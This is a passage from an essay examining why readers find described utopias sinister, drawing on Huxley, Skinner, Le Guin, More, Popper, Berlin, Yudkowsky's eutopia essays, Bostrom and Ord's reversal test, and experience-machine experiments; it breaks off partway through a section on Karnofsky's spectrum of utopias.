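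But Mond also says that his Inventions Office has thousands of plans for saving labour, and that he could synthesise all food if he wanted to. The Alphas might not have fought over the dull jobs if machines had been doing them. He refuses to use the inventions because of an experiment in Ireland more than 150 years earlier, in which workers became restless and took more soma after the government cut their day to four hours. Those workers' childhood training had left them unfit for leisure. Both experiments are fictional, so they are not evidence about real people.

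If the Controllers abolished the castes but kept the rest of the conditioning, their world would still be sinister, because its clever people would have learned never to want anything inconvenient. If they abolished conditioning as well, the result would be a rich, peaceful country whose people happen to like golf, casual sex, silly films and a safe drug. Many readers would find it vulgar, and some would want to visit.

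Conversely, conditioning would make a harmless utopia sinister. The people in Morris's *News from Nowhere* are kind and reasonable, and Orwell found them only watery. The book would be frightening if it turned out that loudspeakers under their pillows had made them kind.

So conditioning seems to be the main reason the World State sounds sinister, and the castes make it worse. This is only one reader's ranking, but it would be easy to check. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 versions of the World State, and researchers could give each version to different people and ask how sinister it sounds.

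Huxley might have ranked the features differently. Farrell shows that in the same years Huxley favoured eugenics and thought dictatorship and propaganda might be needed to save civilisation. He began the novel as a parody of Wells's *Men Like Gods*, but he mainly objected to control by people who wanted a docile market of consumers, and was more comfortable with control by people like himself.

### Skinner's sincere version

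Skinner meant *Walden Two* as a recommendation, but the community in it also deliberately shapes its children. Its founder, Frazier, shows it to visitors, including a psychology professor named Burris and a philosopher named Castle, who dislikes nearly everything he sees.

In Skinner's *Walden Two*, children finish their ethical training by the age of six. At three or four, each child is given a lollipop dusted with sugar so that even one lick will show. They may eat it later only if they haven't licked it, and they learn to put it out of sight and play a game. Later, tired and hungry after a long walk, the children have to stand for five minutes in front of bowls of hot soup. In a harder version, a coin toss decides which half of the group must wait another five minutes.

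Castle calls the lollipop lesson "sadistic tyranny" and says he would rather be put on the rack than wait for the soup. He exaggerates, since plenty of parents make hungry children wait until everyone is at the table. Frazier says that he never uses punishment and that his lessons hurt much less than the ordinary miseries they prevent. The lessons also teach Skinner's children to wait, whereas the Delta babies' conditioning leaves them unable to enjoy books and flowers.

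Still, some details are disturbing. Karnofsky had read only a summary when he imagined an ominous pressure not to complain, but the novel does contain such pressure. Frazier explains that while the children wait for their soup, "any groaning or complaining is a wrong answer".

Karnofsky also pictured everyone being scared to challenge some unknown enforcer. That has less support, because Skinner describes people who find the rules easy to follow. Karnofsky says the summary reminded him of *Brave New World* and *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, so he may have borrowed the fear from them.

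Skinner had doubts of his own. According to Time's *Skinner's Utopia* (1971), he later said that both Burris and Frazier represented him, and that writing the book was a kind of self-therapy. Burris worries that the soup lessons might produce silently resentful children, and suspects that Frazier has not tested most of his methods and is relying on faith. But the debate favors Frazier. SF Encyclopedia's *Skinner, B F* describes Castle's arguments as full of "feeble bluster", and a reader who notices an author helping one side will trust that side less.

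### One way of life for everyone

Readers have at least four reasons to be suspicious of a happy world. One is Karnofsky's complaint that everyone there seems to live the same way. When an author describes one family's evening of chess and string quartets, readers tend to assume that other families do the same, though the author hasn't said so. A travel article about an evening of fado in Lisbon doesn't have this effect, because everyone knows that some people in Lisbon dislike fado.

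The suspicion is reasonable when the author describes a rule. In *Brave New World*, women have to take a "Pregnancy Substitute" at 21, and Lenina's friend warns her that four months with one man is bad form. More's Utopia forbids people to leave town without permission. When an author describes only a custom, the reader has to guess whether anyone may ignore it, and a short summary rarely makes this clear.

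### People trained to be content

When people say they are happy, that is good evidence that their society is good only if people in a bad society would be less likely to say so. Suppose that 90 percent of people in a good society would say they were happy, and 30 percent in a bad one. Hearing a randomly chosen resident say so should then triple the odds that the society is good. But if training makes 99 percent of people say it in either kind of society, the odds don't change.

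Skinner's *Walden Two* illustrates the problem, perhaps unintentionally. Castle, a visitor, asks Mrs Nash, who looks after the young children, whether those who miss a picnic feel jealous. She doesn't understand the question. Frazier tells her he hopes she won't try to, leads the visitors away and offers her puzzlement as proof that jealousy has almost vanished. He might be right, or she might only lack practice in talking about jealousy.

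If people's statements carry no information, they can't show that Frazier is right, that Mrs Nash is secretly miserable, or that people's smiles are fake, as Karnofsky imagined. Readers have to look for other evidence, as Mond does when he concludes from the rise in soma use that shorter hours had not made the Irish happier.

The Deltas are a harder case, because their happiness may well be real. When John says that it is natural to believe in God, Mond answers that people believe whatever they have been conditioned to believe. He has a point, since every child is taught, without being asked, to like some foods and be ashamed of some behaviour. An objection to all shaping of people's preferences would also apply to ordinary families.

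The Deltas' training seems wrong because it takes abilities away from them for somebody else's benefit, and because nobody could honestly justify it to them. A parent can tell a grown daughter why she had to wait for her dinner as a child, and the daughter may make her own children wait too. It is hard to imagine a Delta of normal intelligence thanking a nurse who told him she had given him electric shocks so that he would spend more on sports equipment.

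### Somebody else has decided

Skinner thought that critics of *Walden Two* objected only to the planning. In *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (1956), his debate with the psychologist Carl Rogers, he complained that these critics would have admired the same way of life if they had found it in some remote corner of the world.

He may have been right about that, and an upbringing isn't better just because nobody planned it. But a planner has power, and may misuse it or refuse to give it up. Frazier confesses that he has had only one idea in his life, "the idea of having my own way". In a passage reprinted as Education Week's *Walden Two* (1990), he attacks democracy as the despotism of the majority and says he sympathizes with the minority, but neither group can vote him out.

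Skinner's safeguard was to make the controllers members of the group they control, so that they would have to live with the results. Time magazine asked who would set the standards of good and evil in such a society, or even decide what counts as pleasure, once the controllers could change what people enjoy. Skinner's safeguard does little to restrain controllers with that power, because they could make the people around them content with the results.

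Wells's utopias have a similar weakness. Morton observed that an enlightened minority always imposes the new society on everyone else, whether princes, airmen or a self-selected order called the Samurai. This may be partly why Orwell disliked the garden suburb, though he didn't say so.

Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote the classic protest against planned happiness in *Notes from Underground* (1864). He was answering Nikolai Chernyshevsky, whose novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) includes a vision of happy workers in a palace of glass and metal. Chernyshevsky believed that people would behave well once they understood their own interests. Dostoevsky's narrator, a bitter retired official, replies that planners always leave out people's interest in choosing for themselves, even when they choose something harmful. He says that people given every earthly blessing would still do something destructive, out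 of ingratitude and to prove that they were not piano keys for someone else to play.

People value making their own choices, but that doesn't mean they would wreck a good life to prove they can choose. The narrator is weak evidence that they would, since Dostoevsky made him spiteful and lonely, and he even claims to find pleasure in toothache. His most useful complaint is that nobody would be able to stick out their tongue at the palace, but a society could easily fix that by allowing such mockery.

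Farrell (2023), in *George Orwell's Dystopian Socialism*, connects this narrator with Orwell's review of *Mein Kampf*. Orwell wrote that socialists offered people a good time, while Hitler offered them struggle, danger and death, and a whole nation flung itself at his feet. The German example is weak evidence about utopia, because Germans in the early 1930s were suffering from mass unemployment rather than too much comfort, and Hitler promised them jobs as well as danger.

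### Popper and Berlin on blueprints

The philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin argued that the danger goes well beyond bad planners. Popper, who had left Austria before the Nazis took over, set out his case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and in the lecture "Utopia and Violence". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Planners who want to rebuild a whole society must choose a final goal before they start.
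2. No scientific method can show which final goal is right.
3. People with rival goals therefore can't settle their dispute by argument, and those in power will have to suppress the others.
4. The rebuilding takes decades, so they must also stop people from changing their minds about the goal.

Popper added that planners who change everything at once can't learn from their mistakes, because they won't know which change caused which result and will have silenced the people who might have told them. He preferred piecemeal reform aimed at definite evils such as hunger and disease, partly because people agree about evils much more easily than about ideals. Karnofsky's poll fits this well, since "no one goes hungry" did far better than any complete utopia.

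Berlin argued in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) and later essays that genuine goods can conflict, as liberty does with equality or justice with mercy, so that having more of one means having less of the other. He concluded that a society with all of them in full is impossible even in theory. But people who believe in such a society will think that any sacrifice is justified to reach it, because it would last forever. Berlin said that they go on sacrificing people while the society they promised never arrives.

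He also warned that someone who claims to know what people truly want can coerce them in the name of their own freedom. Oddly, the best example in *Brave New World* is John, who tells the Deltas that he will make them free "whether you want to or not", then throws away their soma, the only thing they have asked for.

History gives these arguments much of their force. The Bolsheviks promised a classless society, and Stalin's collectivisation starved at least 3.5 million peasants. But defenders of utopian thought have several good replies.

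Describing a society is different from imposing it. Popper's third step requires a planner with the power to force a single goal on everyone, and most utopian writers have never had any power. Bellamy's admirers held debates, and members of Twin Oaks, a Virginia commune founded in 1967 on the model of *Walden Two*, have always been free to leave. A small community that tries things out and drops what fails is closer to Popper's piecemeal reform than to the blueprints he feared.

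The essay *Utopia, or What is Left of the Future?* points out that the failure of the Soviet Union refutes utopia only if the Soviet Union was one. Alexander Bogdanov, who helped found the Bolshevik Party, described an equal and peaceful society on Mars in his 1908 novel *Red Star*. He kept his Marxist ideals after the revolution but detested Lenin's methods. So the ideal alone did not produce the terror. Popper could answer that people willing to use force often end up in charge, as Lenin did.

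The essay rejects the idea of utopia as a fixed blueprint that rulers impose from above, and argues that this is no loss. It keeps utopia as a picture of an unrealised world that people would work towards democratically, compromising between their conflicting desires. This concedes most of what Popper and Berlin wanted, but still allows people to describe a very different society.

Berlin's argument is also strongest against perfection, which Sargent says utopian writers hardly ever promise. If a future has infinite value, any chance of reaching it can seem to justify any number of deaths, but a finite benefit has to be weighed against them. Killing 1,000 people for a 1 percent chance of saving 50,000 would save an expected 500, for a net loss of 500 lives, even leaving aside whether anybody has the right to do it.

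Karnofsky doesn't see why thinking about utopia should be especially dangerous, since people with strong views about present-day policy can also decide that the end justifies the means. He is partly right, but restoring a country's families, farms and law courts after abolishing them all is harder than repealing a bad tax, which a government can usually do within a few years.

### The child in the basement

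Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) is partly about the reader's suspicion. The narrator describes a happy city by the sea on the day of its summer festival, and keeps worrying that readers won't believe in it. She blames a bad habit of considering happiness "as something rather stupid", and invites readers to add whatever they like, such as new technology, a harmless drug or an orgy.

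The narrator then asks readers whether they believe in the city now. Assuming that they don't, she describes a neglected, terrified child locked in a basement room. Everyone in Omelas knows that their happiness depends on the child's misery. If anybody so much as spoke kindly to the child, the city's happiness would end. Most people come to accept this, but a few leave and never return. After describing the child, the narrator asks whether the people of Omelas are more credible now.

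Many readers find Le Guin's city of Omelas more believable once they learn that its happiness depends on a child's suffering. They have been waiting for a catch, so the story convinces them more when it supplies one, even though the city becomes less plausible as a place. Le Guin gives no mechanism by which the child's suffering could produce good harvests or good weather. She took the bargain from William James, who used it to argue that people would feel it was hideous to accept happiness on such terms. His point was moral, and neither he nor Le Guin gave any reason to think that happy societies need a victim.

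Readers are sometimes right to suspect that a pleasant society depends on hidden harm. Comfortable people have often lived off the labour of people they seldom saw, as English tea drinkers did when slaves grew their sugar. The citizens of More's *Utopia* work short hours partly because slaves do some of the worst jobs. Readers are right to ask who cleans the drains in a city of leisure if the author never mentions it.

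Some improvements have no such victim. Doctors eradicated smallpox, and nobody has found that this required anyone to suffer in secret, as the child in the basement does. The campaign took money and effort, as any large project does, and anyone can look up how much.

### When to be suspicious

A suspicion is worth taking seriously if the author has given some reason for it. These questions separate the three societies fairly well.

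| Question | World State | Walden Two | Omelas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do people say they are happy? | Conditioning before and after birth | Training in self-control, as well as a pleasant life | They have a pleasant life |
| What can an objector do? | Take soma or go into exile | See a counsellor or leave | Leave, but not help the child |
| Can residents vote out their rulers? | No | No | Le Guin leaves this vague |
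| Who pays? | The lower castes | Young children, mildly | One child, terribly |

The World State in *Brave New World* deserves its sinister reputation. Readers have good reason to question the planners in *Walden Two*, but nothing in the book justifies imagining a secret police. The government of Omelas seems pleasant, but the city's happiness depends on a monstrous bargain that keeps one child in misery.

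Readers have to guess at whatever an author leaves out, and novels are a misleading guide. Novelists need a plot, so contented towns in fiction hide terrible secrets far more often than real ones do. Someone who has read many such novels may come to suspect every contented town. Stuart Armstrong's idea of a siren world, a bad world selected because it looks good, gives a better reason for caution, but it applies only if someone chose the description for its appeal.

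Readers can notice their habit of finding peaceful worlds sinister by imagining the same description applied to a real place. If a newspaper reported that people in a Danish village worked four hours a day and spent their afternoons on chess, music and tennis, few readers would suspect brainwashing. Most would want to know how the village paid for it and whether they could move there.

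## Would a better world frighten us because it is better?

We can easily imagine moving to that Danish village, because its people want much the same things we do and simply have more time for them. A good society several centuries from now might be harder to like, since its people would probably disagree with us about what matters.

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the good results of a very good future would themselves shock people from our time. In his view, the shock wouldn't depend on a hidden victim, like the child in Omelas, or on terrible things people had done to bring that future about.

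### Benjamin Franklin in the present

Yudkowsky chose Benjamin Franklin as an example of a clever, forward-looking man of the eighteenth century. If someone dropped Franklin into the early twenty-first century, he would probably agree that life had improved. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened.

People tend to miss this because, looking back from the present, they see history as a movement from absurd conditions, such as women not having the vote, to normal ones. Yudkowsky says that films from the 1940s and 50s, in which a man may slap a woman, seem more alien to him than modern films set hundreds of years in the future. In the sixteenth century, people set fire to cats for entertainment. Anyone who grew up thinking this was normal would find some of our habits just as strange.

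Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Some later improvements would have shocked people in every past century.
2. People today are probably still wrong about some important things.
3. A very good future would have corrected some of those mistakes.
4. Some of those corrections would shock people today.

The second step is hard to deny, since it would be odd if ours were the first generation to get everything right. The fourth doesn't hold for every good future. A world exactly like ours but without malaria would be much better, and nobody would find it disgusting. The argument works best for distant futures in which people have changed their morals and customs as well as their medicine.

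Yudkowsky also uses the idea to explain why utopias are dull. He argues that authors who want to show how marvellous life would be under their politics try to make it look comforting and safe. Orwell had complained that the inhabitants of utopias mainly want to avoid fuss. Yudkowsky concludes that utopia is "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull", while eutopia is scary.

### Inventing a world that offends its author

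Yudkowsky tried to write a story set in a better world where he would be out of place. He didn't want to visit a future that had adopted all his opinions. He also didn't deliberately make the world worse, since that would have produced another dystopia. Whenever he thought of an idea that was arguably good but offended him, he added it.

For example, he got rid of textbooks. In his invented world, talking about science in public is as rude as telling someone how a film ends, because it spoils the pleasure of finding out. This offended him because he loved the idea of science as knowledge that belongs to everyone.

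To his surprise, the result appealed to him more than any future he had proposed seriously. He had designed those to look sober and safe, with everything voluntary and "clearly lighted exit signs". He began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might really be a good idea. He also wondered whether his older, safer visions appealed mainly to people in constant danger of death, and might not suit people who are less frightened.

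In the textbook example, whether it is acceptable to keep science secret depends largely on that danger. One reader said he would treat a guide to the rest of his life like a video game walkthrough and mostly leave it alone, but he would still look up the cure for cancer. Keeping science secret would be monstrous while people are dying of diseases that others know how to cure. It might be tolerable once nobody needed the answers urgently. Yudkowsky favours a loud and scary future only "so long as no one dies permanently".

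He is describing his own reaction to a world he invented, and he chose every idea in it because he could see something good about it. He thinks a world that fits one person too well can be a trap for that person. He has also never managed to invent another world that shocked him as much.

In a companion essay, *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky turned the exercise into a method. He thinks utopias and dystopias both confirm a reader's existing moral views. A libertarian who reads about a free market paradise or a nightmare of regulation will come away thinking "Guess I was right all along." A weirdtopia is a third kind of world, strange by the author's standards and at least arguably better than the author's utopia.

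In his utopia for public understanding of science, everyone over nine understands evolution and crowds treat great scientists like rock stars. In the dystopia, people think science is boring and possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, science is secret and people join research groups through fearsome initiation rituals. Someone you meet may know only very basic science, but like you, they will have made a revolutionary discovery for themselves.

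He left five weirdtopias blank, for economics, sex, government, technology and the mind, and readers filled them in. One reader proposed a society that regards wealth as a kind of cheating and expects people to live by their wits with as few goods as possible. Another suggested choosing a president at random each year without telling the person chosen. Officials would follow the president around, write down anything that sounded like a decree and carry it out after the term ended.

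Hardly any of these sound better than an ordinary utopia, which suggests that the exercise is difficult. What counts as weird also depends on the reader. One reader said Yudkowsky's sexual utopia, which had no jealousy and no embarrassment about sex in public, already seemed like a weirdtopia to him. Novelists may do better. In *Weirdtopias in science fiction*, a discussion on the same forum, one person nominated Neal Stephenson's *Anathem* (2008), in which scholars live apart from the public in something like monasteries.

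### Could Franklin be right?

A reader of *31 Laws of Fun*, where Yudkowsky repeats the example, asked how we know the world has improved since Franklin's time, and suggested that he might be horrified because parts of our world are horrifying. Another reader replied that the things likely to horrify him are either actually bad, such as nuclear bombs, or break a taboo that people have rightly dropped, such as gay marriage. A third objected that people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values.

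The third reader has a point, because this sorting of Franklin's reactions assumes that our values are correct. Franklin might be right to object to some things that most of us accept. As a young man, he gave up meat for a time and thought of catching fish as "unprovoked murder". Americans now kill more than nine billion chickens a year, most of them after short lives in crowded sheds, and if this disgusted Franklin, he wouldn't be reacting to an improvement.

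We also have a general reason to distrust the impression that morals keep improving. Suppose people's values were a number that moved up or down by 1 at random in each generation, with no tendency to get better. The typical distance between our values and those of people *n* generations ago would be the square root of *n*. People a hundred generations ago would be about 10 units away from us, those twenty-five generations ago about 5, and those four generations ago about 2. Each generation, including ours, would look back and see history moving steadily towards its own values.

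Real values don't change purely at random, because people give reasons for changing them. Franklin owned slaves and later became president of an abolition society. Some changes, such as the end of smallpox, would also count as progress by his original values. His son Francis died of the disease at four, and Franklin regretted for the rest of his life that he hadn't inoculated him.

A future that people from many centuries would all call better in some respects has a stronger claim to be a eutopia than one that only its own residents admire. It could still contain things that horrify us, and we would have to hear the residents' reasons for them. If we stopped being horrified after a few years there, that would be weak evidence that those things were good, because people get used to bad customs too.

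Yudkowsky says most possible changes would make things worse, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying fallacies. Suppose that only 5 of 100 large changes to a society would be improvements, and that 80% of both the good and the bad changes would shock us. Then 4 improvements and 76 mistakes would shock us, so a shocking change would have the same 5% chance of being good as any other. His argument is therefore a reason not to reject a future merely because it disturbs us, but not a reason to prefer it.

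### More's slaves and travel permits

Modern readers of More's *Utopia* look back at an ideal from the past, as Franklin's descendants would. Islanders who want to visit a friend in another town need a letter from the governor with a date of return. Anyone caught outside their district without one is brought home in disgrace and punished severely, and the punishment for a second offence is slavery.

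The Utopians' slaves wear chains, often made of gold to show how little the Utopians value it. Many are citizens who committed serious crimes. Others are foreigners whom the Utopians bought after they were condemned to death abroad, and some are poor foreign labourers who volunteered. Slaves do the butchering, because the Utopians think that killing animals destroys compassion. If slaves rebel, the Utopians kill them like wild beasts.

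English readers in 1516 would have found much of this familiar. A statute of 1388 had required labourers who left their district to carry a letter stating why they were travelling and when they would return. English courts also hanged thieves, a practice More attacks earlier in the book, so forced labour could look merciful to someone who had watched those hangings.

Those readers had more reason to be startled by customs that hardly bother anyone now. Utopian couples can divorce by mutual consent, people of different religions live together in peace, and a few women become priests. Thomas More himself didn't live by all of this. He defended burning heretics, and six were burned while he was Lord Chancellor. At the end of the book, a narrator who shares his name says that many Utopian customs struck him as absurd, above all living without private property or money. Scholars still disagree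 about how much of the Utopian way of life More would have wanted.

*Utopia* therefore has some of the features of a weirdtopia, and several things it got right would have offended people at the time. More took the travel permits and slaves, more or less, from the world around him. They repel modern readers because people now care more about personal freedom, not because the island is too advanced. A utopia written today probably has its own equivalent of the travel permit, which neither its author nor most of its readers would notice.

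### Preferring the present because it is the present

Readers may also recoil from a described society just because it is unfamiliar. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of things because it is current. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) use the term only when that preference is a mistake, and they review experiments that seem to reveal the bias.

In one experiment, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large bar of chocolate, then offered everyone a swap. Since the gifts were random, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but roughly 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that this may not be a mistake, because the students could have grown fond of their mugs.

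A survey of electricity customers in California is closer to the case of utopia. One group had a reliable supply, while the other had more power cuts and lower bills. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep their service and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's. Of those with more power cuts, 58.3 percent chose to keep their service and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

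The researchers hadn't assigned these customers at random, so some may have had good reasons for their choice. But it is hard to believe that so many households on each side happened to have the service that suited them best, or that many had come to like power cuts. If people react to whole societies the same way, residents of a utopia and residents of our world would each refuse to swap, and neither refusal would be strong evidence of which society was better.

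### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a test for detecting this bias, mainly to answer people who oppose making humans more intelligent. It works for anything that comes in degrees. Many described utopias offer much longer lives, so lifespan makes a good example:

1. Ask whether it would be bad overall if people lived longer.
2. If the answer is yes, ask whether it would be good if they lived shorter lives instead.
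3. If the answer is no, the person believes that the present lifespan is better than anything slightly longer or shorter.
4. Ask them why. If they have no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

The test is based on the fact that very few points on a curve are peaks. If a graph shows how good life is at each possible lifespan, most points on it will be on a slope, where either a longer or a shorter lifespan would be better. American life expectancy rose by about thirty years during the twentieth century, and it would be a coincidence if it had stopped at exactly the best number.

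The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test. In a report on biotechnology, it expressed many worries about longer lives and then wondered whether people already live too long. It decided that it would not want to shorten lives and that the present average was not ideal. Bostrom and Ord think the council should have explained why both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse.

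Someone can pass the test by giving a reason. Bostrom and Ord discuss these four:

- Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The change may cost more than it is worth. If everyone grew four inches taller, they would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit.
- The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains.
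- The change may benefit only different people who don't yet exist, and some philosophers think there is no duty to create happy people.

Evolution is a poor reason to favour the present lifespan, because it favours leaving descendants rather than having a good life. Disruption is a better reason, since longer lives would upset pensions and careers, but most of that disruption would happen only once, while the extra years would be permanent. Someone might also fear that dictators would rule for centuries. That is a serious worry, but shorter lives would remove dictators sooner, so anyone relying on this argument must also explain why we shouldn't want shorter lives.

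Bostrom and Ord added a second test to deal with such replies. Suppose doctors can slow ageing enough to add ten years to everyone's life, and people refuse the treatment. Then pollution threatens to shorten lives by ten years, and the treatment would cancel its effect. Nearly everyone would now accept the treatment. Many years later the pollution clears, so people will live ten years longer than they do today. Hardly anyone would want to undo that by, for example, taking up heavy smoking.

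People who give these answers end up with the same ten extra years they first refused. This is awkward for them, because they have accepted the treatment and declined to reverse it, and any drawback of living longer would arise however they gained the years. But they may refuse to take up smoking because they object to making people ill, whatever lifespan they think is best. That would weaken the test, since someone can think a change is slightly bad and still think it wrong to poison people to prevent it.

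The result is more mixed for a world with much less sadness. Most people who dislike that idea would not want a world with more sadness either. They could reply that grief is the right response when a friend dies. That is a good reason not to abolish grief, but it doesn't justify the present amount of sadness, much of which comes from depression or from losses that a better society would prevent.

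Neither test can settle whether people should live for a thousand years. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive for large changes, because the best point may lie partway. Someone could consistently welcome another twenty years of life and agree with Williams that an endless life would go wrong. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that defenders of the present can pass it in a way they overlooked.

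A utopia also changes many things at once. Driving on the right suits a country whose cars and road signs are built for it, and moving only the cars to the left would be a disaster. Each custom in a society may be the best one given all the others, even if a different set of customs would be better. Testing one feature at a time could therefore make either the existing society or the utopia look better than it is.

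### Telling people they are already in the machine

Philosophers have tested for status quo bias with a thought experiment that Nozick published in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined an experience machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They would really be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, but they wouldn't know it. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

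People who refuse the machine are also refusing to give up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the scenario in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, students imagined a man coming to the door to explain that, through some mix-up, their whole life had been a computer program, and to ask whether they wanted to be unplugged.

De Brigard gave one version of the story to each of three groups of 24 students. Of those told nothing about their real life, 54 percent wanted to leave the machine. Only 13 percent did when told they were really in a maximum security prison, and only 50 percent did when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real.

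Each group had only 24 students. Three students chose prison, twelve chose Monaco and thirteen chose the unknown life, so the last two results differ by one person. In a group that size, a result of 50 percent is compatible with a true figure from about 30 to 70 percent. De Brigard also didn't give anybody Nozick's original story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the 13 percent as the general result of reversing the choice, but it comes only from the prison version, and most people would want to avoid prison anyway.

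The philosopher Dan Weijers ran larger experiments for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year students, and 84 percent preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the story's conditions, such as a fear that the machine might break down. Readers may similarly ignore a utopia's description when they assume that the society must have secret police.

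De Brigard's version has the opposite problem from Nozick's, since it makes the machine the familiar option. Weijers tried to avoid favouring either option by asking students to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine much more. About 55 percent thought the stranger should choose the machine, compared with 16 percent who would have plugged in to Nozick's machine.

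Not all of that 40-point difference comes from status quo bias. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 points to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the two lives. Choosing for a stranger might also reduce the bias, so a fair estimate of the bias's effect is 12 to 24 points. That is enough to change which life the majority chooses, but many people still prefer reality when neither life is the familiar one.

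Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris's life in the machine was also much more pleasant. Someone might value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

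De Brigard still holds his view. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may avoid the machine because they dislike risk, and that some find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Together, the experiments suggest that people care about reality, pleasure and keeping the life they know. Utopia doesn't require anyone to give up reality, so the important question about its readers is why they want to keep that life.

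### Good reasons to stay

The philosopher Basil Smith argued that De Brigard's students might have been rational. Smith thought that people who leave the machine lose their friends and the places they know, and that it makes sense to hold on to such things (Weijers 2019, *There's No Place Like Home*).

One of Weijers's own stories has this feature. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), a person leaves the machine and finds that most of their family and friends are in other machines or never existed. Their real father is there, but he isn't the man they know as Dad. Weijers used the story as an example of status quo bias, but anybody who loved the man they knew as Dad would have a good reason to go back into the machine.

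He later tested how much the appeal of reality depends on relationships. When he offered an experience machine to 140 Americans, 42 percent thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and that they would never meet them again in either world. The machine would only simulate their company. In this group, 68 percent thought they should accept.

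People also seem more willing to change their experiences if they can stay in the real world with the people they know. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) found that 29 percent of participants would use the machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He was a lifelong socialist, but he thought that if something valuable exists, people have a reason to keep it even when they could replace it with something a little better. If only the total amount of value mattered, a museum should destroy a good painting whenever that would produce a slightly better one. Cohen also thought people can reasonably treasure things because of their own history with them. He had used the same pencil eraser since he became a lecturer, and he didn't want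 a better one.

Cohen's argument applies only to things that are valuable, and a large enough improvement can outweigh it. It gives people a reason to keep their friendships, languages and old buildings, but not malaria or the slavery in More's *Utopia*. It also doesn't justify the Californians' preference for their power cuts, unless they had some better reason than being used to them.

This kind of conservatism would let someone pass the reversal test without claiming that the present is the best possible state. A woman may refuse to exchange her husband for either a kinder or a crueller man without thinking he is ideally kind, simply because she doesn't want a different husband. Similarly, a reader can refuse to leave for a utopia while admitting that it is better than our world.

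The people in that utopia would have their own friends and old erasers, and the same reason not to exchange them for ours. So Cohen's argument is about what people should keep, and can't show which society is better. It also gives someone who hasn't been born yet, and has no attachments to either world, no reason to prefer ours. For people alive now, it is a reason to improve things gradually, so that they can keep more of what they love.

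Franklin would lose a great deal if he came to our time alone. Nobody would need a printer who could set type by hand, and everyone he had known would be dead. He might reasonably decline the trip even if he agreed that we live better than he did. In 1773 he told a French friend that he would love to see America a hundred years later, and joked about waiting out the century in a cask of Madeira with a few friends.

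## Which descriptions have attracted readers, and what did they do differently?

Franklin wanted to take a few friends with him into the future, and most readers would probably want the same. A utopia may therefore be more attractive if its description lets readers keep what they already love. Some writers have tried this, while others have given their utopias faults, set most of the action elsewhere or left out the details. If any of these techniques works, readers dislike utopias at least partly because of how writers describe them.

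All these writers face a dilemma that Karnofsky describes. An abstract description, which stresses freedom and choice, lets readers imagine keeping their own way of life but gives them little to picture. A detailed description is easy to picture but tends to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. For example, hardly anyone objects to a world where people eat when and where they please, but one where everyone eats together in a hall at seven is easier both to imagine and to dislike.

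Nozick mentions another drawback of vagueness in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If a movement's plans are vague, each follower can assume they are exactly what he or she wants. Two people may both support "a fairer society" when one pictures equal pay and the other pictures higher pay for harder work.

### The present without its worst parts

Karnofsky's most cautious utopia is the present world without cancer. He then suggests removing anything else that seems clearly bad, such as other diseases, hunger, racism and violence that people haven't agreed to (which would still allow boxing).

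Subtraction avoids the dilemma. Readers can picture the world in great detail because they already know the street they live on, and the author hasn't invented anything they might dislike. Subtraction also has the best survey evidence, since every feature that scored 4.5 or more in Karnofsky's poll was a subtraction.

Karnofsky admits that such a world won't sound amazing. Demographers have estimated that ending cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because most of the people cancer would have killed would later die of something else. Ending cancer would still spare families a great deal of suffering, but it would fall short of a utopia.

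A longer list would do more, but it would also change things that aren't on it. Without poverty, few people would clean hotel rooms at night for low wages. Hotels would have to pay much more, buy machines or ask guests to make their own beds. Someone who imagines the present world without poverty probably hasn't considered this, so long lists may appeal partly because readers don't work out the consequences.

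### Between a cure for cancer and permanent bliss

Karnofsky puts the world without cancer at the conservative end of a spectrum. At the radical end, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time, which many people would call a dystopia. He expects most readers to find a satisfying point in between, and he describes two such points.

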